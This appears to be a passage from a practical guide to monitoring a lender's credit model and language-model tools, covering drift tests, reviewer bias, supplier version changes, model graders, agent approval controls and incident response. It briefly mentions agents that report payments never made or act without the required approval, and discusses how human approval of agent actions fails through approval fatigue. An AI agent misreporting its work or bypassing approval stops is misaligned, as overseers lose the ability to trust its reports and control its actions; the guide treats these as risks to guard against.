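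The sequential test needs more files on average, but the lender doesn't have to choose a sample size by guessing how much errors will rise. A severe fault that raises errors to 10% would set off the alarm after about 150 files, whereas a lender using a fixed sample would wait for all 680. The test is very slow to detect a rise to 5%, because its factors are designed for a rise to 6%.

Detection also takes longer if the model works well for a while before it drifts. After 680 files at a 4% error rate, the score would typically have fallen to about 0.07. If the error rate then rose to 6%, the score would take about 600 more files to climb back to 1. The lender can limit this delay by restarting the score every quarter. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year below 5%, it would then have to raise the alarm level from 20 to 80, which increases the average wait for an alarm at a 6% error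 rate from about 700 files to 1,000.

### How much sooner the alarm comes

Zhang and colleagues combine corrected estimates with a sequential test that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. The test sets an upper limit on the baseline error rate and a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If the limits have, for example, 1% and 4% chances of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most their sum, 5%.

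In one experiment, the researchers monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the pictures. At each step they had one correctly labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones, which a larger classifier labelled provisionally. In another, they monitored a small language model as it answered exam-style questions, which they made harder from step 200.

| | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
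| True average error passed the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm using labelled cases only | About step 800 | About step 530 |
| Alarm using the corrected estimate | About step 760 | About step 500 |

The corrected estimate shortened the delay by about a fifth for images and an eighth for questions. A method that used no labels from the monitoring period never raised the alarm in the image experiment. Better provisional labels led to earlier alarms. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the strongest labelling model tested, the alarm on the question task came at about step 450. Poor provisional labels can delay the alarm, because the test must allow for the corrected estimate's wider possible range.

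The researchers achieved these gains while allowing an unusually high total chance of a false alarm, 25% unless they stated otherwise. A lender that wanted 5% would wait longer for an alarm when drift occurred. The researchers also created the drift themselves, using noise in one experiment and questions that another model had answered wrongly in the other.

The test tracks the average since monitoring began, so a long good record makes it slower to detect a decline. If the lender's model ran at 4% for a year and then jumped to 6%, its average would take another year to pass 5%, even with perfect labels. Quarterly restarts also reduce this delay.

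A small baseline sample can also prevent an alarm. With 680 baseline files and a 4% error rate, the simplest formula that Zhang and colleagues mention gives an upper limit of about 8.7%, so a rise to 6% would never set off the alarm. Their own method uses a tighter formula, but a large baseline sample would still help the lender.

### When reviewers' decisions serve as labels

The lender already pays for ordinary reviews of the 2,000 applications its model is least certain about each month, and could use each final decision as a label at no extra cost. But reviewers see the model's answer and often accept its errors, so these labels overstate the model's accuracy and can even hide drift completely.

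Suppose the model's errors on these files rise from 240 to 360, and reviewers still wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions. In the last column, reviewers also become more trusting and catch only a third of the errors.

| | Before drift | After drift, half caught | After drift, a third caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's real errors | 240 | 360 | 360 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 120 | 180 | 120 |
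| Correct decisions they reverse | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Apparent model errors | 138 | 196 | 136 |
| **Apparent error rate** | **6.9%** | **9.8%** | **6.8%** |
| **True error rate** | **12%** | **18%** | **18%** |

If reviewers still catch half the errors, a six-point rise in the error rate looks like a three-point rise, but if they now catch only a third, the model appears to have improved slightly.

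In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much this can inflate a score. They asked 410 people recruited online to label quotes from community conversations by theme. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others did not. Five people labelled each quote, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three of them chose.

They then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, which counts both missed and unnecessary labels against the model and equals 1 for a perfect match. The same model scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, so the difference came from the labellers.

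Seeing the same suggestions also made people agree with each other more often, so a lender could not rule out this problem by checking that its reviewers agree. The themes were open to interpretation and the labellers were not experts, so loan officers working from bank statements might copy fewer answers, but the lender would have to measure this.

A blind subsample corrects the estimate. The lender picks 400 of the 2,000 files at random, and an expert fully rechecks them without seeing the model's answer or the reviewer's. In the last column's situation, the expert would typically find the model wrong on 72 of the 400, while the reviewers' decisions would show only 27 errors. The difference is 45 files, or about 11 percentage points. Adding this to the 6.8% error rate estimated from the reviewers' decisions gives about 18%, the true rate. This is the same correction as before, with reviewers'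 decisions as the provisional labels.

The 400 files also show why the reviewers' figure was wrong. The reviewers had corrected only 24 of the 72 errors, so their catch rate had fallen to a third. The sample has therefore revealed two problems for the lender to fix, one with the model and one with its reviewers.

If the lender only wants to know whether accuracy has changed, it can use cheaper labels from reviewers who decide without seeing the model's answer. In the earlier example, these reviewers were right 85% of the time and disagreed with the model on 23.4% of the uncertain files. After the drift, that share would rise to 27.6%. Detecting the change takes about 650 blind reviews, for a total of £5,200, compared with about 200 full rechecks, for a total of £8,000. A change in the disagreement rate is a reliable sign of drift only while the reviewers' accuracy stays the same, so the lender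 should still fully recheck some of their files.

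## Reviewing and monitoring language models and agents

The lender's credit model gives one of two answers, and an expert can say which is right. Suppose the lender also starts using a language model run by an outside supplier to write a half-page summary of each application for its reviewers. Many summaries of the same file would be acceptable, so there is no single correct answer to score them against. The lender can instead check that the income figure matches the payslip, that the summary mentions every missed payment, and that it adds nothing that isn't in the file. If a summary that fails any of these checks counts as an error, the earlier arithmetic for error rates and sample sizes still works.

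A model can also summarize the same file well on one run and badly on the next. *GardenBench* (2026), a small test that its developers run on language models every day, cites AI agents whose success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when they had to succeed on all eight runs. If every task had a 60% chance of success on each run, only about 2% would succeed eight times in a row, so the agents must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. The lender should run each test case several times and report both the average pass rate and the share of cases that pass every time.

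Agents, which are language models with tools that let them act, can take hundreds of steps to finish one task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error that spoils the task, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 200-step task 13%. Real agents do better when they notice and correct their mistakes. Still, a reviewer who checks individual steps and finds 99% of them correct could be reviewing an agent that fails most of its tasks.

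### When the supplier changes the model

The name a customer uses to call a model may not refer to a fixed version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented how to pin a model, or keep using a fixed version. Two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. Over 19 months, DeepSeek moved the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases.

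The lender should request a pinned version and record it with every output, along with the date, the settings, the hosting company and the lender's own instructions to the model. The host matters because Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Pinning has limits, though. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the version the company had tested. Suppliers also retire old versions, so a customer can usually only postpone a change.

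Changing a model's version can matter a great deal. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of several models the same instructions for grading a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. They then compared the models' grades with people's. The table shows how often the model and human grades matched exactly on one of the study's two datasets.

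| Change of version | Simple instructions | Detailed scoring guide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 52.6% to 52.3% |

GPT-5 mini did much worse than its predecessor with one set of instructions and better with the other, so a customer could not have predicted the result from the model's general reputation. A new version can also improve on average while making mistakes the old one did not. With the simple instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, yet across both datasets 5.7% of the grades went from right to wrong.

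There is less evidence on unannounced changes than on these upgrades, which a customer would choose. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on one scientific prediction task for 18 months and found that an undocumented update in November 2024 sharply changed the size of their errors within a day. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual trial, code from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a silent change by the supplier, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the result.

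### A monitoring routine

The core of the routine is a fixed set of test cases that the lender reruns on a schedule and whenever anything changes, including its own instructions. Suppose it has 500 old applications and compares the pinned version with a proposed replacement:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 420 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 |

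The share of good summaries rises from 90% to 92%, although a difference of ten cases could easily be due to chance. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends also tracking the share of cases whose outcome changes, which here is 70 out of 500, or 14%. Someone should read these cases, although a change is not necessarily a failure. The most important are the 30 that went from right to wrong. If most of them involve self-employed applicants, the lender might reject the new version despite its better average.

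Some outcomes would change even without an update, so the lender should also run the old version twice. If 5% of outcomes differ between those two runs, the update accounts for about nine of the 14 points.

If the lender could predict which cases an update will break, it could send only those to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested signals such as the new model's confidence and found that none worked best for every task or every update. They used small models that anyone can download, and many of their signals need access to a model's internals that hosted services do not provide. For now, the lender has to run the test cases to find out which ones an update breaks.

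*RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh cases. The lender could add 100 recent applications each time, since the fixed set will not contain new kinds of applicant or document.

The time at which a model is tested can also affect its score. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a pinned version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Its average score showed no lasting drift, but about 20% of the variation followed daily and weekly cycles, with swings of up to 14% of the scale. The study covered only one model and one problem, and the cause of the cycles is unknown, but a lender that tested the old version of its model on Tuesday morning and the new one on Saturday night might mistake such a cycle for an effect of the update. It can avoid this by alternating between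 the two versions during the same hours.

Between full tests, a much cheaper check can show that something has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities they gave to the most likely next pieces of text. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over four months, the researchers found 37 likely changes among 189 hosted services. The method works only if a service reveals these probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace did. It also cannot show whether a change matters, so an alarm is a reason to run the 500 test cases.

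Test cases cannot replace a check of live work. Each month, the lender should score a random sample of real summaries with its checklist and count complaints, corrections and abandoned tasks. These counts are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Reviewers who stop reading the summaries will also stop correcting them, so a fall in corrections may not mean the summaries have improved. Abandoned tasks are ambiguous too, so the lender should ask people why they abandoned them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by the user's reason. In 32% of cases, people were supplying missing information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they already had enough help to continue alone.

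### Using one model to grade another

Scoring hundreds of summaries by hand is expensive, so many organisations have a second language model do it. That model makes mistakes too, so the lender should have people score a random sample without seeing the model's scores, then compare the two sets of scores.

Raw agreement with people can overstate how well a model grades. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as graders and found that 85% agreement with people on one common test corresponded to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement explains part of this gap. The 85% figure also excludes comparisons that people called a tie, where graders may do worst.

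Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone relies on a grader: report kappa, swap the order of the answers when comparing two, repeat the grading at least three times, use at least two different datasets, and look for bias even when the grader is very consistent. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts every time but chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when 50% would be neutral.

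**Correcting the error rate.** The lender can correct for a grader's mistakes if it knows how often they happen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two numbers, which the lender can estimate from the summaries that people also graded: q₁, the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and q₀, the share of bad outputs that it fails. The observed pass rate p includes good outputs that the grader rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes. Solving for the true share of good outputs gives

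true pass rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the grader passes 90% of good summaries and fails 70% of bad ones. If it passes 84% of all summaries, the true pass rate is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 90%. The true failure rate is therefore 10%, although the grader fails 16% of summaries. If the true failure rate doubled to 20%, the grader would fail 22%, so a ten-point rise would look like a six-point rise.

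The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If people graded 300 summaries and found 30 bad ones, and the grader had failed 21 of those 30, the 95% interval for q₀ would run from about 52% to 83%. That uncertainty alone would put the real failure rate anywhere between 8% and 14%. The estimate becomes very unstable when the grader passes bad outputs nearly as often as good ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. An alternative is the prediction-powered correction described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues also applied to a language model with another model as grader.

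A new version of the summarising model can make the old correction wrong. Suppose its bad summaries read more smoothly, and the grader now fails only 50% of them. If 10% of summaries are still bad, the grader would pass 86%, and the old correction would give a failure rate of 6.7%. The update would seem to have removed a third of the errors, although the true failure rate had not changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one correction for several models without justification. Yu and colleagues tested models acting as graders, and their results show that updating the grader can cause the same problem. People should regrade a sample whenever either model changes.

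**Known biases.** Some biases early studies found in graders have faded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how many verdicts changed when two answers swapped places, beyond those that changed when the same comparison was repeated. The swap changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 for two older models, and at most six more for five models from 2026. But the newer models reacted to an emotional tone or an invented citation as strongly as the older ones.

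The evidence on whether length affects graders' verdicts is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between the two. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five newer models marked it down. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five graders preferred longer answers and one preferred shorter ones. These studies used different texts and measures, so the lender should test its own grader by padding some good summaries and checking whether the verdicts change.

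Graders may also favour their own outputs, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found with models that grade answers about images and text. Using a grader from another supplier reduces that risk. But agreement between two graders is weak evidence that both are right, because Lukassen and colleagues found that different kinds of grader tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

### Approving an agent's actions

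A bad summary does little harm until someone relies on it, but an agent's mistake can take effect immediately. Having a person approve every action is one safeguard, but it usually leads to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

The best published figures on human review of agents come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since most of the actions were probably safe. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early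 in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was announcing the check as its new default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The company still advises people to personally review important changes to live systems.

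Users approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's February 2026 research, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That can work for programming, where people can often undo a change, but interrupting an agent does not reverse a payment it has already made. The figures also do not measure whether people interrupted in time.

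Requiring approval only for irreversible or costly actions greatly reduces the number of requests. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for developers were irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving everything takes more than eight hours. Approving only the eight irreversible actions takes 40 minutes, even at five minutes each, which is enough time to read an invoice. The share would be higher for an agent that mainly sends email, and Claude classified the actions, so an organisation should count its own agents' irreversible actions. The weakness is that someone has to list the dangerous actions correctly in advance.

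Reviewing records after a task is finished does not interrupt anyone and can reveal patterns that no single request would show, but it cannot prevent the first loss. The reviewer should sample whole tasks and check the result first, for example whether the right supplier received the right amount. If the result is wrong, the log of steps should show where the error occurred. Checking only the agent's closing message is not enough, because it may report a payment that never went through.

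These arrangements work best together. A person can approve the agent's plan, which people seem to read more critically than individual actions, and then approve only the few irreversible actions. The agent can take its other actions without approval, and a reviewer can check a sample of them from the log.

### A worked list for an office agent

Suppose the lender has an office agent that can read files, send email and pay suppliers' invoices. Approving a payment takes three minutes and costs £1.60 in staff time. The agent gets 1% of payments wrong, and the approver catches half of those. Leaving aside correct payments that the approver wrongly blocks, approval pays when

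0.01 · 0.5 · L > £1.60

where L is the loss from a wrong payment. The stop is therefore worthwhile for losses above £320. If tired approvers catch only 5% of errors, the figure rises to £3,200. Adding more stops can thus make each existing stop less useful. The lender might settle on this list:

| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read files needed for the task | Log | Changes nothing |
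| Read other staff or customer records | No access | The agent could copy private details into an email |
| Edit or delete a file | Log; keep the old copy for 30 days | Staff can restore it |
| Email a colleague | Log | A mistake is usually cheap to correct |
| Email a customer or supplier | Stop | Nobody can reliably recall it |
| Pay up to £300 to a known supplier, matching an order | Log; limit the daily total | Approval costs more than it saves |
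| Pay a larger or unmatched invoice | Stop | A wrong payment may be hard to recover |
| Add a supplier or change bank details | Stop; a second person phones the supplier | One error misdirects every later payment |

The £300 limit on single payments needs a limit on the daily total as well, because a fault could produce a hundred small wrong payments. The payment software should enforce both limits, since the agent may fail to follow an instruction. Keeping old copies of files allows an otherwise irreversible action to be undone, which is often better than making the agent stop first.

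If the agent sends customers 200 routine emails a day, requiring approval for each one will recreate approval fatigue. The lender could let the agent send fixed templates in which only the name and appointment time vary, and hold an email for approval only when the agent writes its own text or attaches a file. The lender could also decide when to require approval based on who would bear the consequences. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer usually lets the agent work without approvals but goes back to checking each action when the work affects other teams.

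When an agent stops for approval, the approver should see the evidence as well as the request. For a payment, this means the invoice and order, and for an email, the full message with its recipients and attachments. An approval should cover only that exact action. If the agent then changes the amount or the recipient, it must request approval again.

The lender should test the agent on a copy of its systems, with a dummy mailbox and a payment service that moves no money. It should run each test task several times. A run should count as a success only if the final result is right and the agent stopped to ask wherever the list requires, because an agent that pays the right invoice without asking has still bypassed the control.

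### Official guidance and its gap

SR 26-2, the main model guidance for US banks, excludes generative and agentic AI, so it contains no agency procedure for reviewing or monitoring language models and agents. Rao and colleagues at NIST report that practitioners have asked for guidance on monitoring methods but set no requirements themselves.

Rules that depend on how an organisation uses AI leave a different gap. Once they apply, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties would cover an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness, as well as the lender's credit model. They generally would not cover an agent that pays invoices, even though it could lose more money within hours.

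A bank that ranks an agent by exposure, as it would a credit model, should count everything the agent has permission to do as well as what it usually does. An office agent that normally pays £200 invoices but could empty the account has an exposure equal to the full balance until someone sets a limit. The bank can apply the controls it already has for staff. If a clerk needs a second signature for payments above £5,000, the agent should need one too, and a person should provide it.

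## Responding to a drift alarm

A drift alarm shows that a measure has moved, but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. If many loan applicants suddenly seem to have no income, the lender may need to repair a data feed or respond to a recession. Practitioners find it hard to identify the cause. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 31 described trouble locating a fault among a system's parts, the most commonly reported problem. None monitored the whole system, from data preparation to the business that uses the answers, so a fault can start in a part that nobody is measuring.

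### Finding the cause

The lender should start with checks that take hours and need no labels.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed or altered software | Compare 20 recent application forms with the values the model received; rerun 100 old applications | The values differ, or old applications get new answers |
| Changed population | Recalculate the baseline error rate for today's mix of applicants | The recalculated rate matches the current one |
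| Changed relation between features and correct answers | Fully recheck similar files from both periods | The model is wrong more often about the same type of applicant |
| Changed reviewer behaviour | Compare reviewers' decisions with those full rechecks | The model's error rate is steady, but reviewers catch or wrongly reverse a different share |

The first check is the data feed, because a fault there can look like any of the other causes. If incomes arrive as zeros, applicants look poorer, the model refuses people an expert would accept, and reviewers override it more often. The timing also helps identify a feed fault, which usually starts at a particular hour, often just after a software release.

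The next step is to check whether chance could explain the alarm. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) measures how well a credit model's scores separate good borrowers from bad ones, and resamples data from the two periods being compared to see how much that measure varies by chance. In one simulated example, separation fell by 20.5%, just past an alarm threshold of 20%. The margin of error included falls smaller than the threshold, so Wang's rule is to monitor more often before starting a full investigation.

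The analyst tests for a changed population by reweighting the old data to match the new mix. Suppose the lender's model is wrong on 3% of direct applications and 8% of those from brokers. When brokers send 20% of applications, the overall error rate is 4%. Brokers' share then rises to 40%, and full rechecks show an error rate of 6%. Applying the old error rates to the new mix gives 0.6 · 3% + 0.4 · 8%, or 5%. The change in mix therefore accounts for half the rise, and the lender still has to find the cause of the other half.

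Wang does the same with all the model's inputs, giving more weight to old applicants who resemble the new ones. In one simulation, separation fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Separation on the reweighted old data was 20.7%, so the change in population explained nearly all of the fall. In another, separation fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but it was 75.4% on the reweighted data, which suggested that the problem was in the model.

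Wang tested the method only on simulated data, and the procedure stops once a changed population explains the fall in performance. The lender should go further, because a model that separates borrowers poorly is failing current applicants, whatever the reason.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding subgroups with a large loss of accuracy, then testing which changes in inputs or outcomes could explain the loss. An expert still has to confirm the cause.

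A change in overrides can come from the reviewers or from the model, so the reviewers' work needs a separate check. If overrides on the uncertain files fall by a third but full rechecks show that the model is still wrong on 12% of those files, reviewers are probably catching fewer errors, and the lender should look at staffing, instructions and minutes per file.

### Choosing a response

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve lists several responses to a deteriorating model, including overlays (adjustments on top of its output), recalibration and redevelopment, and leaves the choice to each bank. The table lists responses from mildest to strongest.

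| Response | What justifies it |
|---|---|
| Watch more closely | The change is small or may be chance, and there is no sign of harm |
| Raise the review rate | Errors have risen in cases that reviewers can identify and judge well |
| Move the decision threshold | One kind of error has become too common, but the model still ranks applicants well |
| Adjust or recalibrate | The ranking still holds, but the probabilities are wrong |
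| Retrain | The relation between features and answers has changed lastingly, and there are enough reliable new labels |
| Fall back to an earlier process | Errors exceed the agreed limit, and a repair will take time |
| Withdraw the system | No available repair would bring errors within the limit |

The lender doesn't have to try these in order. If a fault is harming many people, it should fall back first and diagnose afterwards.

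Raising the review rate is often the quickest response, but it needs more reviewers. Suppose errors among the 8,000 higher-certainty applications rise from 2% to 6%. Reviewing them all would now bring a net gain of about £18,400 a month, but it would take 2,000 hours, or about 18 more reviewers, so the lender would probably have to fall back instead.

Moving the threshold is faster than recalibrating the model. Suppose the lender grants a loan when the model gives at least a 0.8 probability that an expert would grant it. After a change in the economy, experts would grant only 70% of applications scored 0.8 and 80% of those scored 0.9. The lender can raise its threshold to 0.9 the same day, although it will then refuse more creditworthy people. Recalibration corrects every score but requires rechecked files from the whole range of scores. Neither method helps if the model no longer ranks applicants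 correctly, for example if those scored 0.9 are no safer than those scored 0.7. Wang's measure depends only on the ranking, so it could stay the same while the probabilities become badly wrong.

Whether to return to an earlier process also depends on the fault. Restoring the previous version of the model will fix a bad update, but that version may be just as wrong as the current one if rents have risen and neither version uses rent as an input.

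### How retraining can build the fault in

Retraining on recent data may not fix drift, because that data may contain the fault that caused it. If an income feed has sent zeros for a month, a model trained on that month's data may learn that income hardly matters, and it will then make new mistakes once someone repairs the feed.

Labels can also be wrong. If the lender trained a new model on the final decisions of the increasingly trusting reviewers described earlier, about 13% of the labels on uncertain files would be wrong. Of those 256 wrong labels, 240 would repeat the old model's errors.

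Even with perfect labels, a retrained model that improves on new cases can get worse on old ones. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that retrains a model on a different population but must not give its existing patients worse predictions. It proposes a score, based on how much the data and the model have changed, to help decide whether to replace the old model. In tests on synthetic data and images, the score closely tracked the actual loss of accuracy. But the lender can measure that loss directly by running both versions on fully rechecked files from before and after the drift.

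Before retraining, the lender should repair the feed, remove the damaged records and get labels from full rechecks. It should also consider whether the change will last, because a model trained on December's applicants may work poorly in March.

### Changes approved in advance

If a lender needs fresh approval for every retrained model, the faulty model it is meant to replace may stay in use during the wait. US medical-device regulation can shorten a similar wait through a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it seeks permission to sell a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

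FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed, tested and installed, and assess their impact. The guidance also includes a flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The FDA's December 2024 edition describes how such a plan works:

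1. The plan states what triggers retraining, such as observed drift or a set amount of new data.
2. The manufacturer keeps test data separate from training data and sets the pass marks in advance.
3. It compares the new version with both the original and the most recent one.
4. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install it.

The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If the lender let each version be half a percentage point worse than the last, six updates could raise its error rate from 4% to 7% even though each update passed its test.

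The December 2024 edition allows a retest if the manufacturer finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when a test machine breaks, but retesting could also let an inadequate model pass. A model with a 5% chance of passing each independent test has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. An organisation that copies this rule should log every attempt and have someone independent approve each retest.

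A change that falls outside a predetermined change control plan, or doesn't follow the plan's agreed method, will probably need a new application. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) also calls for monitoring the combined effect of successive changes. It warns that these plans make the first application more complex and that some countries may not accept them.

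The lender isn't bound by these rules but can use the same method. It might approve quarterly retraining in advance, as long as the inputs and type of loan stay the same and the new version does no worse than either the original or the current version on fully rechecked files. Adding a new source of data, such as social media, would need separate approval.

### A response plan for the lender

The lender should agree on its response before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep lending. SR 26-2 recommends procedures for responding to problems and clear responsibility for each task. In Naveed and colleagues' review, 30 sources reported organisational or skill gaps, such as unclear ownership. The limits and deadlines below are illustrative.

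| | Level 1: investigate | Level 2: stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Renters pass 60% of applicants, or another drift measure passes its threshold | Full rechecks put the error rate at 6% overall or 8% for any group, or income is missing from 5% of a day's applications |
| Who acts | The model's named owner | The head of credit risk or a named deputy |
| First deadline | Acknowledge within one working day | Stop automatic decisions within one hour |
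| Next deadline | Find the cause within five working days, or pass the alarm to the head of credit risk | List the affected decisions within two working days |
| Decisions already made | Keep a list in case the alarm becomes more serious | Hold unsent letters and recheck the decisions most likely to be wrong |
| Ends when | A second person accepts the recorded cause | Someone other than the model's owner approves a restart |

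The person with authority to stop the system should not need anyone's permission to use it, and their pay should not depend on how many loans the lender grants. The lender should also practise stopping the system, because an untested shutdown procedure may not work.

If the lender stops the model, applications will keep arriving, and its five reviewers can handle only 2,200 of the 10,000 it receives each month. The lender might keep an older scorecard ready for small loans, send larger ones to staff and pause advertising. It should test this arrangement before it has to stop the model.

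Decisions already made are harder to correct. Suppose a faulty update goes unnoticed for half a month, during which the model makes 5,000 decisions and gets 300 wrong, 100 more than usual. Fully rechecking all 5,000 would cost £200,000. Rerunning the applications through the repaired model and having people recheck only those whose result changes would cost much less. The lender can then offer loans to people it wrongly refused and contact borrowers who may struggle to repay.

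This works for a bad update or a broken feed, but not when the relation between features and correct answers has changed, because no repaired model exists yet. In that case, the lender could invite everyone it refused during the affected period to ask for a new decision from a person.

### Two failures from 2020 and 2021

Two older cases show how much the speed of the response depends on which signal is available.

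The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a medical records company, to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model began giving false warnings after Covid-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson and colleagues report that the hospital's committee on clinical AI took the model out of use in April 2020.

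*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that daily sepsis warnings rose by 43% early in the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%, so warnings per patient more than doubled. The count didn't measure how many warnings were wrong, but it was available immediately, and a committee had the authority to act.

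Zillow, a US property company, used price forecasts to decide what to pay for homes it planned to resell within months. When growth in house prices slowed in 2021, Zillow found it had paid more for many homes than it now expected to sell them for. It stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, citing a backlog of work, and announced in November that it would close its home-buying business. Its third-quarter results included a write-down of about $304 million.

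Zillow had an earlier signal of forecasting problems that year, when prices rose faster than it expected and the error increased its profits. A lender could miss a similar signal by investigating unexpected defaults but not unexpectedly good repayment. Zillow's managers also chose how aggressively to buy, so the loss reflects those decisions as well as the forecasting error.

### False, late and ignored alarms

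A more sensitive alarm catches faults sooner but wastes more time on false alarms. Suppose a sensitive alarm gives 24 false alarms a year and catches a real fault after half a month, while a less sensitive one gives two false alarms a year and catches a real fault after two months. As before, a fault costs £100,000 a month and has a 10% chance of starting each quarter, or about 0.4 faults a year.

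| Expected annual cost | Sensitive alarm | Less sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Losses before detection | £20,000 | £80,000 |
| Total if each false alarm costs £8,000 | £212,000 | £96,000 |
| Total if each false alarm costs £500 | £32,000 | £81,000 |

The £8,000 would pay for 200 full rechecks, and the £500 for a few hours of checking the feed and the log of business events. The lender can afford the sensitive alarm if those cheaper checks resolve most false alarms, but the less sensitive one is better if every alarm leads straight to rechecks. The lender can also group alarms that share a cause, so that it doesn't investigate the same broken feed ten times.

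People may start to ignore even well-chosen alarms. The lender should track how long each alarm waits for a response, how often staff close one without recording a cause, and how often the same one returns. If someone closes twenty alarms in two minutes, they probably didn't investigate them. The lender should also ask why if someone raises a threshold after each alarm.

A long period without alarms may mean the monitoring software has stopped working. If it should produce an average of two false alarms a year at random, the chance of none in two years is only about 2%. The lender can test both the software and the staff by placing a false shift, such as a day of zero incomes, in a copy of the monitoring data and timing the response. Only the person running the test should know when it will happen, and that person should step in before anyone stops the real system.

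## Producing evidence that an auditor can test

Suppose the lender tests its drift alarm with a day of false zero incomes, and staff respond within the hour. An auditor who arrives eight months later can rely on that result only if someone recorded it at the time. When asked how they work, staff may describe the written procedure rather than what they actually do, so auditors give more weight to records that the work itself produces.

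### The records each control should leave

| Record | Contents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry and tier decision | The system's purpose and owner; its tier, the reasons for it and who challenged them | Why does this system have this level of control? |
| System log | Time, inputs, model version and output for each decision, and whether a rule sent it to a person | What did the system do? |
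| Review record | What the reviewer saw, decided and why | Did a person consider this case? |
| Seeded-error results | Each planted case, right or wrong, and what the reviewer did with it | Do reviewers catch errors without reversing correct decisions? |
| Monitoring report | Each measure beside its threshold, with the date someone approved the threshold | Did anything change enough to need action? |
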